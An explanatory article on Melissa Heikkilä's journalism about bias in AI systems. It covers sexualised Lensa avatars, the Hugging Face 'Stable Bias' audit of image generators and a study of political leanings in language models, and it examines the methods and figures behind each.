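# Melissa Heikkilä's Reporting on Bias in AI Image Generators and Language Models

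## What did Melissa Heikkilä write about AI bias?

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist who has covered artificial intelligence (AI) for MIT Technology Review and the Financial Times. In 2022 and 2023, when image generators and chatbots first reached the general public, she wrote several articles about bias in both. Some cover stereotypes in the output of text-to-image systems, which turn written prompts into pictures. Others cover the political leanings of language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text and can then write or classify text.

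She came to AI from general news and European policy. She studied at the University of Helsinki, worked for two years at the Finnish daily Helsingin Sanomat, and joined The Economist in October 2017. She then moved to Politico Europe to cover technology, as Roush reported in *Heikkilä hired by Politico to cover European tech*. At Politico she covered AI policy in London and Brussels, according to *Melissa Heikkilä*, a speaker profile from the technology conference Slush. She started at MIT Technology Review in May 2022 and left for the Financial Times, where she began as AI correspondent on 27 January 2025, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkila as AI correspondent*.

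At MIT Technology Review she also wrote The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly newsletter on AI. Karen Hao, an earlier senior AI reporter there, wrote it before her, according to the staff page MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*. Heikkilä tended to cover bias first in an article with experts and company replies, then in a newsletter that gave subscribers her own view.

### The pieces on bias

In September 2022, just after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Heikkilä reported that a search for "Asian" in its training data (the material from which a model learns) returned almost nothing but pornography. Three months later, she wrote about her own experience in MIT Technology Review's *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (2022). The next spring, *See how biased AI image models are for yourself with these new tools* (Heikkilä, 2023) covered software from the AI company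 Hugging Face for exploring stereotypes in generated pictures. In August 2023, she reported on a study by Shangbin Feng and colleagues of the political leanings of language models.

| Date | Where | Subject | Kind of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | MIT Technology Review | Sexualised avatars from the Lensa app | First-person report |
| 13 December 2022 | The Algorithm | Lensa again | Opinion |
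| 22 March 2023 | MIT Technology Review | Hugging Face's tools for exploring image generators | News report |
| Soon afterwards | The Algorithm | Bias in image generators | Commentary |
| 7 August 2023 | MIT Technology Review | Political bias in language models | News report |
| Soon afterwards | The Algorithm | Political bias again | Commentary |
| 19 September 2025 | Financial Times | Bias in medical AI tools | News report |

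The labels in the last column slightly oversimplify the first Lensa piece. Like a news report, it includes named researchers and replies from two companies, but Heikkilä is also the test subject, and at one point she asserts in her own voice that Lensa's developers chose to put men in space suits and women in "cosmic G-strings".

### How the two kinds of model learn

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model trained on captioned pictures scraped from the web. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of rounds, the model can start with pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears. A second model called CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which learned to match pictures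 with descriptions, turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide each step.

A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified. If someone asks for a doctor without mentioning sex, skin colour or clothes, the model fills these in from whatever tended to accompany the word in its training data. *Critical Topics*, Cybernetic Forests' class notes on AI images, describes the data set as the larger input and the prompt as only a way of navigating it, though users think of their prompt as the input.

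Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a free collection of more than five billion captioned images that outsiders could inspect. Willison (2022), in *31st August 2022*, describes how he and Andy Baio built a searchable database of 12 million of the 2.3 billion images used to train Stable Diffusion. Their sample was not random, because it came from a part of the collection selected by an aesthetic score. In the Lensa article, Heikkilä pointed out that OpenAI and Google had not opened the data behind their own generators, DALL-E and Imagen, to the same kind of search. She added that those systems used similar data, which suggested a problem across the industry. LAION-5B's openness also led to its removal. *A Filter in the Shape of Us*, by Cybernetic Forests, recounts that the collection went offline in late 2023 after the Stanford researcher David Thiel found links in it to images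 of child abuse.

Language models learn by a similar kind of correction, but they predict words instead of noise. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the program hides a word in a scraped text, often the next one, and the model predicts it. Wrong predictions change the model's internal numbers. Developers then adjust the model for a particular use, such as a chatbot that declines certain requests. If the scraped texts mostly call nurses "she", the model will too, because that is the better prediction, and no one has to program the stereotype in. A developer who wants a different result has to change the data or adjust the model after pretraining.

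Heikkilä's pieces cover two kinds of bias. Social bias is a systematic tendency to show or treat groups such as women or Black people in a stereotyped way, and political bias is a systematic lean towards one political side in a model's answers or judgements. Both can come from scraped data, and they overlap, since the proper role of women is itself a political question. They have to be measured differently, however. If a generator draws nearly all doctors as men, a critic can compare that with the actual share of women in medicine. No comparable figure exists for the correct answer on taxation, so a researcher has to choose a standard before calling a model left-leaning.

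### The Lensa test

Lensa, a photo-retouching app released by Prisma Labs in 2018, became a craze in late 2022 with Magic Avatars, a feature that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into portraits in fantasy, comic-book and other styles. According to *Avatars Gone Wild*, a short account of the affair, users uploaded 10 to 20 photos, chose a gender and paid $5.99 for 100 images on top of a subscription. Lensa's terms of service prohibited nudes.

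Heikkilä's colleagues had shown her flattering pictures of themselves as astronauts and warriors, and she hoped for something similar. Of the 100 avatars the app made of her, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in very scant clothing and openly sexualised poses. In a couple, she seemed to be crying. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and she wrote in MIT Technology Review that this seemed to be the only thing the model had picked up from her selfies. Many of the pictures were of generic Asian women in the style of anime or video games. A white female colleague got a couple of nudes and some cleavage, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's.

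Then she told the app that she was a man. Several of the new pictures showed her clothed and in neutral poses, sometimes wearing a white coat that could have belonged to a chef or a doctor. In the newsletter the next day, also in MIT Technology Review, she wrote that she looked assertive in these pictures and, most important to her, that she could recognise herself. The contrast looks cleaner in the newsletter because she left out something she had reported in the article, that the app produced female nudes and sexualised poses even under the male setting. She gave no count for the male setting in either piece, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

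Heikkilä traces the bias first to the training data. LAION-5B was drawn from the web, so it includes many pictures of undressed women and many racist and sexist stereotypes. Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had examined a similar data set and found pornography, racist stereotypes and explicit images of rape. The more often a kind of picture recurs, such as Asian women in sexual scenes, the stronger the association in the model. CLIP added to the bias. Aylin Caliskan, a researcher at the University of Washington who had studied it, told Heikkilä that it associated women with sexual content and men with careers in fields such as medicine and business.

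The bias depends on people's decisions as well as on data. Heikkilä cited Ryan Steed, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, who pointed out that somebody has to choose the data, build the model and decide whether to correct it. Prisma Labs instead attributed the bias to humanity. Its spokesperson replied that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, though in different ways, and that because Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered web data, neither Prisma nor Stability.AI, the company behind the model, "could consciously apply any representation biases". Prisma also said that it was working on the problem and had altered the relation between certain words and images, but gave no details.

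This reply may well be sincere, but it doesn't address Steed's point, which was about decisions, not malice. Stability.AI said it had released the original model with a safety filter that would have removed such pictures, and Lensa does not appear to have used it. If so, at least one decision was Prisma's own, which weakens the reply further. The missing filter can explain why a paying customer received nudes, but not why an Asian woman received so many more of them than a white colleague. The training data remains the likelier cause of that difference.

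Heikkilä went further in the newsletter. She called Prisma's answer "not good enough", arguing that somebody had consciously chosen the colour schemes, the scenarios and which body parts to highlight. She was partly guessing, since she wrote that the male setting "probably" applied different prompts. That is plausible, because users chose only their photos and a gender. But nobody outside Prisma had seen the prompts, and without them it is impossible to tell how much of the difference the company wrote into the app and how much came from Stable Diffusion.

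### What one person's test can show

The test shows that an ordinary customer who uploaded selfies could get back sexualised pictures she had not asked for, from a popular app whose own terms prohibited nudes. One case is enough to show this, and hers was not the only one. The Hustle's *Why is this AI app undressing female users without their consent?* describes hypersexualised images of women and lightened skin tones.

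Heikkilä's test can't show how often Lensa sexualised people's avatars, or whose avatars it sexualised. All 100 of her avatars came from her own selfies, so any quirk in those photos could have affected the whole batch. She compared her results with those of a handful of colleagues, whose photos differed from hers as well as their ethnicity, and she decided herself which poses counted as sexualised. These limits don't make her conclusion wrong, but the figure of 30 in 100 describes her order from Lensa and should not be read as a rate for Asian women.

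To get a rate, someone has to query the model directly rather than through an app, using fixed prompts and many images per prompt, and changing one thing at a time, such as the occupation or the word for a person's gender. Work of this kind already existed when the Lensa article came out. A month earlier, Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes*, had reported on research by Sasha Luccioni at Hugging Face. Heikkilä directed readers in her newsletter to a tool of Luccioni's in which Stable Diffusion depicted doctors and architects as white men and maids as women. Caliskan, Federico Bianchi and other researchers also carried out a systematic study, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised in a policy brief. They found stereotypes in Stable Diffusion's response to ordinary prompts about traits, occupations and objects, even when the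 prompts did not mention any demographic group. That last result makes it much less likely that Heikkilä's Lensa avatars were a fluke of her selfies. Her March 2023 article was about a larger audit of this kind, the Stable Bias study by Luccioni and three colleagues.

### Her return to the subject

Heikkilä returned to bias in a Financial Times report of 19 September 2025 on AI tools for doctors. MIT News names her as its author, and the full text also ran in The Irish Times as *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* (2025). She draws on several studies instead of a first-person test, and the possible harm is now to people's treatment rather than their image. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 recommended a much lower level of care for women and suggested that some patients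 treat themselves at home. In a separate study, the same team found less compassion in answers to Black and Asian people who sought mental health support. Researchers at the London School of Economics found that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarised social workers' case notes.

OpenAI responded that many of the studies had tested an older version of GPT-4 and that it had improved accuracy since. That is a reasonable caution about the numbers, especially now that GPT-4 is several generations old. The report's most telling result came from the MIT team, which gave models patient messages with the same clinical content but different writing, a kind of comparison the Lensa test could not provide. When a message contained typos, informal language or uncertain phrasing, the models were 7 to 9 per cent more likely to advise the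 patient against seeking medical care, which could disadvantage people who do not speak English as a first language.

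## How did the Hugging Face tools reveal stereotypes in image generators?

In March 2023, Heikkilä reported on free web tools that let readers look for stereotypes in image generators. Researchers at Hugging Face and Leipzig University had built the tools for a study of three text-to-image systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and versions 1.4 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. According to her article, DALL-E 2 produced white men 97 per cent of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". The systems' makers, OpenAI and Stability.AI, said they had introduced fixes, such as blocking prompts likely to produce offensive images, but Heikkilä wrote that the tools "show how limited these fixes are".

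She told readers that the paper was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. A revised version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with differences that affect the 97 per cent figure.

### From prompts to clusters

Heikkilä's Lensa test had relied on one person's selfies. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues instead gave all three systems the same prompts in *Stable Bias* (2023). The prompts asked for a "photo portrait" of someone in each of 150 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, both without an adjective and with each of 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious" and "compassionate", that earlier research on job advertisements had linked to men or to women. Each system made ten pictures per prompt, or 210 per occupation, and the three together produced 94,500 pictures.

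The researchers then had to decide how to count the people in the generated images. They refused to have a person or program label each face by gender and race, because gender and ethnicity depend partly on how someone identifies, and the people in the images aren't real and can't be asked. Appearance is a poor substitute, since prompts for Latinx women, for instance, produced people with quite different skin tones and hair. The researchers also worried that fixed categories in a data set would carry over into any model trained on it.

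The researchers used the systems' own pictures as a basis for comparison. They wrote 68 prompts that named an identity, combining 17 options for ethnicity (including none) with four for gender: "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person". Each system generated ten pictures per prompt, 2,040 in total. BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, turned each picture into a long list of numbers, so that people who looked alike got similar lists. A clustering program then merged the most similar pictures until 24 groups remained. In the preprint, they also tried 12 and 48 groups.

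They described each of these identity clusters by the words in the prompts behind it. One consisted mostly of pictures from prompts with "woman" and a term for Hispanic origin, so a new picture assigned to it will probably look like a Hispanic woman to most viewers. The program then assigned every occupation picture to the cluster it most resembled. For "laboratory technician", it assigned DALL-E 2's pictures to a cluster dominated by prompts for white men about twice as often as Stable Diffusion's. It assigned none to the cluster dominated by prompts for Black women and Black non-binary people.

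This method doesn't classify any single picture as "a white man", only as similar to a group of pictures, which makes the results hard to summarize in a headline. But the clusters revealed stereotypes even before the analysis turned to occupations. On the project's demo page, Hugging Face describes a cluster, the fourth largest of the 24, made up entirely of people in large traditional headdresses and drawn mainly from prompts with a Native American term. In another, mostly from prompts for white non-binary people, the figures had similar glasses and haircuts.

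### Using the tools

The Diffusion Bias Explorer grew out of a tool that Luccioni put online in 2022, which covered only Stable Diffusion. DIYPhotography's *This free web tool lets you explore bias in AI-generated images* explains that users of the earlier tool set up two groups side by side and chose an adjective, an occupation and a random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) for each. A screenshot in Vice's *This Tool Lets Anyone See the Bias in AI Image Generators* shows "assertive CEO" on the left and "supportive CEO" on the right. The 2023 version let users compare all three systems on the same prompts.

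A second tool made average faces by finding the faces in a set of pictures, lining them up by their features and blending them into one. A sharp result means the system drew nearly the same face every time, since variety blurs the blend. The third kind of tool was a nearest-neighbour search. The user picked one picture, say of a Black woman, and got back those closest to it in either colourfulness or visual detail. For visual detail, the program counted recurring small patches in each picture, much as a search engine counts words. Luccioni and colleagues found this useful for spotting clichés such as firefighters in red suits and nurses in blue scrubs. They intended the tools for exploration, and took their statistics from the clusters and from automatic captions.

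Most of the tools no longer worked by 2025. Of the ten apps on Hugging Face's *Stable Bias* page, eight showed a runtime error, one nearest-neighbour search was dormant, and only a summary of the findings was running. The Explorer was still down in September 2025, although its code and pictures remained on Hugging Face's *diffusion-bias-explorer* page, where anyone could copy them. The average-face tool on Hugging Face's *diffusion-faces* page failed with a message about "not enough hardware capacity", so the problem may be the hosting rather than the code. Another research team's adapted copy of the Explorer, AIML-TUDA's *FairDiffusionExplorer*, was running in April 2026. The tools were meant to let readers see the bias for themselves, as Heikkilä invited them to do, but readers must now mostly rely on the researchers' account of it.

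### What the systems drew

The preprint measures variety using entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pictures in cluster i. With 12 clusters, entropy ranges from zero, when every picture falls in one cluster, to about 3.58, when the pictures are spread evenly. For prompts that named an identity, the three systems scored between 3.35 and 3.43, close to the maximum. For prompts that named only an occupation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell to 2.30, version 2 to 1.86 and DALL-E 2 to 1.36. All three could draw a wide range of people when a user asked for one, but they didn't do it by default, and most users type a short prompt and accept the default.

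In the published version, Luccioni and colleagues compared these defaults with the American workforce. They ranked 146 occupations by their share of women, split the ranking into fifths, and counted how many pictures in each fifth fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Occupations, by share of women | Women in US workforce (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | DALL-E 2 (%) |
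|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes close to the real figures for occupations dominated by one gender but falls short of them where the workforce is more mixed. DALL-E 2 is much less accurate. In occupations where nearly half the workers are women, only 6 per cent of its pictures were in a woman-associated cluster.

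The results for Black workers follow a similar order. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers (22.1 per cent), clusters associated with "Black" held 16.8 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, 16.1 per cent of version 2's and 4.5 per cent of DALL-E 2's. In the fifth with the fewest (4.7 per cent), the figures were 6.6, 4.8 and 3.9 per cent. DALL-E 2's share stayed between 3.4 and 5.3 per cent in every fifth, so the real proportion of Black workers in an occupation made almost no difference to how often the model produced someone who resembled its own pictures of Black people.

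These comparisons are rough because the woman-associated clusters also contain pictures from prompts for non-binary people, and some pictures of women surely landed in other clusters. The workforce figures are also American, while the systems also have users elsewhere. But a second method that didn't use clusters ranked the systems in the same order. The researchers had a captioning program describe each occupation picture and counted the words for men and women. Among captions that mentioned gender, 38 per cent of those for Stable Diffusion 1.4 mentioned a woman, against 33 per cent for version 2 and 20 per cent for DALL-E 2. Women's average share of the real occupations is 47 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the captioning program has its own biases, but these would have to differ by system to produce that order.

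### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Heikkilä copied her figure correctly from one sentence in the preprint. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that over 97 per cent of DALL-E 2's pictures for both "CEO" and "director" fell in a single cluster, which they described as mostly "white" and "man". Their appendix gives 98.10 per cent for CEOs and 97.62 per cent for directors, or 206 and 205 pictures out of 210.

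The 97 per cent figure measures resemblance to that cluster, which is less uniform than "white men" suggests. Of the identity pictures that formed it, 55.6 per cent came from prompts with the word "man" and 42.1 per cent from prompts that gave no gender. By ethnicity, 56.7 per cent came from prompts with "White" or "Caucasian", 28.7 per cent from prompts that gave no ethnicity, and about 12 per cent from prompts with "Latino", "Latinx" or "Hispanic". The 97 per cent could therefore include DALL-E 2 pictures of chief executives whom viewers would take for Latino men.

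The captions are strong, separate evidence for the word "men" in her sentence. Where captions of DALL-E 2 pictures mentioned gender, they described a man for every CEO and for 99.5 per cent of directors. Only ten of the 210 CEO pictures came from the word "CEO" alone. The rest came from prompts such as "compassionate CEO" and "sensitive CEO", and DALL-E 2 still drew men. Only the cluster supports the word "white". Offert and Phan (2024) repeat the figure in a scholarly article but write of people who looked white and male, which is closer to what was measured.

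The 97 per cent figure also depends on how many clusters the researchers sorted the pictures into. It comes from the version with 12 clusters. On the demo page, Hugging Face used 24 and found 87.7 per cent of DALL-E 2's CEO pictures in the two clusters most associated with white men. The same two clusters held 78.1 per cent of the CEOs from Stable Diffusion 2 and only 43.3 per cent of those from version 1.4. Neither number of clusters is the right one, so "roughly nine in ten" would have been a safer way to put the DALL-E 2 result and would have made Heikkilä's point just as well.

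Accountants may be a better example than CEOs, since 71 per cent of real American chief executives are men, while 62 per cent of US accountants are women. Yet 97.62 per cent of DALL-E 2's images of accountants fell into the same mostly white and male cluster, the same share as its images of directors.

The figure is missing from the main text of the published version, which draws more careful conclusions. In the preprint's summary, Luccioni and colleagues wrote that all three systems "significantly over-represent" the pictures associated with whiteness and masculinity. They also warned at some length about police forces using such systems to sketch suspects. In the published summary, they say first that the pictures correlate with US labour demographics, and then that the systems under-represent marginalised identities to different extents. They dropped the stronger wording and the police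 scenario and added the comparison by fifths, but the main finding stayed the same. Heikkilä could not have known about these changes in March, so her article reflects the bolder preprint.

### Do generators amplify bias or reflect it?

How biased the pictures look depends on what they are compared with. Several researchers have compared them with the real world and found the pictures more skewed. For example, Bianchi, Caliskan and their co-authors found that Stable Diffusion showed 99 per cent of software developers as white, while 56 per cent of US software developers identify as white, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Text-to-image generation machine learning models amplify demographic stereotypes* (2022). Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass did a similar analysis for Bloomberg in 2023. Only one of their pictures of engineers showed a woman, although women make up 14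 per cent of US engineers, according to the summary *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*. Nicoletti and Bass cautioned that skin colour is not the same as race, so they would not compare the skin tones in their pictures with demographic figures. Their caution is also a reason to doubt the 99 per cent figure.

The Stable Bias results are less clear evidence that image generators amplify stereotypes. In the fifth of occupations with the highest share of women, none of the three systems showed a higher share of women overall than actually work in them, though this did happen in some individual occupations. Captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4's images described every receptionist as a woman, compared with 90 per cent in the workforce. DALL-E 2 often went against the stereotype. Women are 92 per cent of American hairdressers, but 87.5 per cent of the captions for its images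 of hairdressers mentioned a man. It seems to have defaulted strongly to men except in the most heavily female occupations.

Workforce statistics can't show whether a model amplifies the bias in its training data, because pictures on the web may already be more skewed than the workforce. Luccioni thought the model did amplify it, telling Gizmodo that it was "like a magnifying glass for inequities of all kinds" because it favours the dominant category unless someone steers it away. If 70 per cent of the CEOs in the data are men and the model always draws the most typical CEO, nearly all of its CEOs will be men.

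In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar compared the gender ratio in Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with the ratio in its training images for the same occupations. At first the model seemed to amplify the imbalance considerably. But captions in the training data often state a person's gender, unlike the researchers' prompts. A photo captioned "female engineer" adds to the number of women counted as engineers in the data, but it mainly affects what the model draws for "female engineer", not for "engineer". Once the researchers accounted for such differences in wording, most of the amplification disappeared.

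That is good evidence that training itself doesn't greatly magnify the imbalance, at least for gender in Stable Diffusion. Someone who types "engineer" still gets skewed pictures, but the finding suggests that developers should check how captions and prompts are worded before blaming the training process.

Developers can also add bias themselves. OpenAI found that filtering explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data made the model more biased, probably because so many of the removed images were of women, and the company had to compensate afterwards. Stable Diffusion 2's developers filtered its training data more heavily than version 1.4's, and the newer model's images were less varied. Luccioni and colleagues call this anecdotal evidence of a trade-off between safety filters and diversity. They seem right to call it anecdotal, since the two versions differ in other ways too.

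### Later systems

All three systems date from 2022, so these percentages don't describe the generators people use in 2026. In 2023, for the published version, Luccioni and colleagues tested another 11 popular models, all built on Stable Diffusion, and found that the variety of people in the images depended on how each model's makers had adapted it.

Companies have also deliberately changed the defaults, with mixed results. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) found that stereotypes persisted despite the companies' efforts to reduce them. In early 2024, users showed that Google's Gemini had overcorrected, putting racially diverse people into historical scenes where they made no sense, including as Nazi-era German soldiers. This was one of the cases behind the remark in Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* that such efforts have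 sometimes backfired. The episode showed that a company can move a generator a long way from the white male default, but that doing so only where it makes sense is harder.

Newer models have not been reliably fairer. Stable Diffusion XL, the successor to version 2, gave people with stigmatised identities darker skin than earlier versions did, with about 30 per cent less variation in skin tone. In research published in 2025, the people Stable Diffusion generated by default still looked white, able-bodied and masculine.

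Hugging Face has also hosted a newer tool for journalists that covers six models, including Stable Diffusion 3. It makes ten pictures per prompt, labels each figure as a man or a woman and records the exact skin shade. Hugging Face's *New AI bias detection tool for artificial images* reports a quick trial in which prompts for doctors in India, Canada and France produced no women. Ten pictures per prompt is a small sample, and the tool uses labels that *Stable Bias* rejected, but those labels let reporters present results without explaining clusters.

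## How did researchers find political bias in language models?

Heikkilä's August 2023 article in MIT Technology Review, *AI language models are rife with different political biases*, covered a study of 14 language models by researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and Xi'an Jiaotong University. She reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-wing and libertarian of the 14, and Meta's LLaMA the most right-wing and authoritarian. The researchers also trained older models on partisan text and found that this affected how well the models detected hate speech and misinformation.

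Heikkilä also spoke to two researchers who were not involved in the study. Soroush Vosoughi, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, said that cleaning the training data would not be enough, because nobody can remove every bias from a vast data set and models tend to pick up even faint ones. He also warned that models often make things up, so their answers may not reflect their "internal state". Ruibo Liu, a research scientist at DeepMind, pointed out that the researchers could run the training experiments only on relatively old and small models.

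In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied the political leanings of existing language models, how partisan training text changed those leanings, and how that text affected a practical task. Unlike the preprint behind Heikkilä's March article, the paper had passed peer review, and it had won a best paper award at a leading conference on language technology.

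### From an answer to a score

The political compass test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". People answer on a four-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then gives them two scores between −10 and 10, an economic one running from left to right and a social one running from libertarian to authoritarian.

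Feng and colleagues needed two ways to put these statements to the models. BERT, a Google model, and related models learn by filling in missing words, so the researchers gave them each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement". They took the ten most likely words for the blank, then added up the probabilities of those expressing agreement ("agree", "support", "endorse") and of those expressing disagreement ("disagree", "oppose", "deny"). The larger total determined whether the answer counted as agreement or disagreement, and a gap of more than 0.3 made it strong. For example, totals of 0.35 for agreement and 0.20 for disagreement would count as "agree", while 0.55 and 0.15 would count as "strongly agree".

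The GPT models write text, so the researchers asked them to respond freely to each statement. A second model, called a stance detector, judged whether each response agreed or disagreed. The researchers collected ten responses per statement, dropped those on which the detector was less than 90 per cent confident, and averaged the rest. As a check, three people read 110 responses. They found a clear stance in 80, and the detector had judged 97 per cent of those correctly.

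Some of the answers had little content, as Heikkilä's opening example shows. She wrote that GPT-2 and GPT-3 Ada, two older OpenAI models, would answer that companies should have social responsibilities, while the more capable GPT-3 Da Vinci would answer that companies exist only to make a profit. Da Vinci's response did plainly agree with the profit statement, but GPT-2's was that a company's social responsibility "is not always of its own making", which is barely an answer.

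The 14 models fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. BERT and related models were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggested that this was because early models learned largely from books and later ones from more liberal web text, and Heikkilä correctly presented the idea as speculation. Bias may also arise after pretraining, when developers tune a model using people's ratings of answers. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a study that compared models with opinion polls and found that models tuned this way leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and better-off people.

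### Training the same model on partisan text

In the second stage, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Meta's variant of BERT, on six collections of text. Three came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums on the discussion site Reddit, with the non-political forums serving as the centre. The researchers used only established sources because they wanted to know whether text that was not openly hateful could still cause bias. They also filtered out potentially hateful posts to avoid creating hateful models.

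Left-leaning text generally moved a model left, and right-leaning text moved it right. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. The 1.60 average probably lets shifts in opposite directions cancel out, since the 6-point shift above would alone bring an average over three collections to 2. Longer training on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes either.

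The researchers also split each collection of text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the political centre than models trained on the earlier text.

Heikkilä described this stage slightly wrongly. She wrote that training reinforced the models' existing biases, making left-leaning models more left-leaning and right-leaning ones more right-leaning. But Feng and colleagues trained the same two models on every collection, and in their most striking case the training reversed RoBERTa's lean. The mistake is understandable, because they wrote in their summary that models' leanings "reinforce the polarization present in pretraining corpora", which refers to the slant of the text rather than the model's original lean.

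The experiment partly supports Vosoughi's point about cleaning. Removing hateful posts did not stop the remaining text from shifting the models. But the researchers left the political slant in on purpose, so they did not test whether balancing the text would work.

### Detecting hate speech and misinformation

In the third stage, Feng and colleagues trained five versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. One was the original model, and the other four had already been trained on left- or right-leaning text from news or Reddit. All five learned from the same labelled examples with the same settings, so they differed only in the partisan text. The hate speech dataset had nearly 160,000 posts, labelled as hateful or not and by the group they targeted. The misinformation dataset had about 29,600 items labelled as true or fake.

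The versions differed little in overall accuracy. The researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of example, such as hateful and harmless posts. For hate speech, it ranged from 88.3 per cent for the right-Reddit version to 88.8 for the left-Reddit one. For misinformation, it ranged from 86.0 per cent for right Reddit to 88.6 for left news. None of the partisan versions did better on misinformation than the original RoBERTa, which scored 88.8.

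Heikkilä reported the breakdown by target group. According to her, left-wing text made models "more sensitive" to hate speech against ethnic, religious and sexual minorities, while right-wing text had the same effect for abuse of "white Christian men". These are the scores for some of the groups, in per cent:

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
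| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

The first half of her claim fits these scores, though the gaps are only one or two points. The second half is less accurate. Feng and colleagues scored white people, Christians and men separately, and had no category for people who are all three. The right-news version beat both left-leaning versions in all three categories, but its lead over the left-news version for white people was 0.13 points, too small to mean anything. The right-Reddit version was the best of the four on white people, no better than the left-Reddit version on Christians, and the worst of the four on men.

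"More sensitive" is also a risky phrase, although Feng and colleagues used it too, and "better at detecting" would have been safer. In statistics, a detector's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of hateful posts that it catches. By that measure, the right-Reddit version was the most sensitive of the four to hate speech against Black people, Muslims, Jews and women. It caught 87.4 per cent of the hateful posts about Black people, against 84.7 per cent for the left-news version. But nearly a quarter of the posts about Black people that it flagged were harmless, compared with less than a fifth for the left-news version. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit caught the most hate speech against white people.

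Heikkilä's account of the misinformation results follows the researchers' own. They found that the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, while the right-leaning versions did the reverse. The results for single outlets are probably based on few items. For National Review, the share of alarms that were correct was exactly 90 per cent for three versions and 81.82 per cent for the fourth, which match 9 in 10 and 9 in 11.

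Feng and colleagues also combined detectors with different leanings. The combination scored 90.2 per cent on the same hate speech data, 1.4 points above the best single partisan version, and 90.9 per cent on misinformation, a gain of 2.3 points. This is a useful result, but combining several detectors often helps whatever their politics. To show that the mix of leanings caused the gain, the researchers would have needed to compare this combination with one made up of detectors that lean the same way.

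Liu told Heikkilä that he would like to see whether the conclusions held for the latest models. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave 13,320 posts from the same source to eight newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, and used prompts to assign the models political roles instead of retraining them. The roles had only modest effects on the probability that a model would call a post hateful. The target group mattered more: on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 for hate speech against LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for hate speech against women. Prompting a model to take on a role differs from training it on months of partisan text, so this doesn't refute the 2023 result, but it gives little reason to expect large effects from a model's politics alone.

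### Objections to the political compass test

Heikkilä wrote that the test was "not a perfect way to measure all the nuances around politics". Feng and colleagues noted that it centres on Western debates, that critics had found its statements vague and its scoring unclear, and that some had said it had a libertarian bias.

The next year, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) raised a more basic objection. It argued that hardly anyone uses a chatbot by giving it a multiple-choice survey, and that the format itself produces many of the answers. The researchers reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models and found that ten had pushed the models to pick one of the four options. When they removed that pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the model that picked options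 most often, from the French company Mistral, gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. The models usually responded that an AI has no personal opinions, and often set out both sides.

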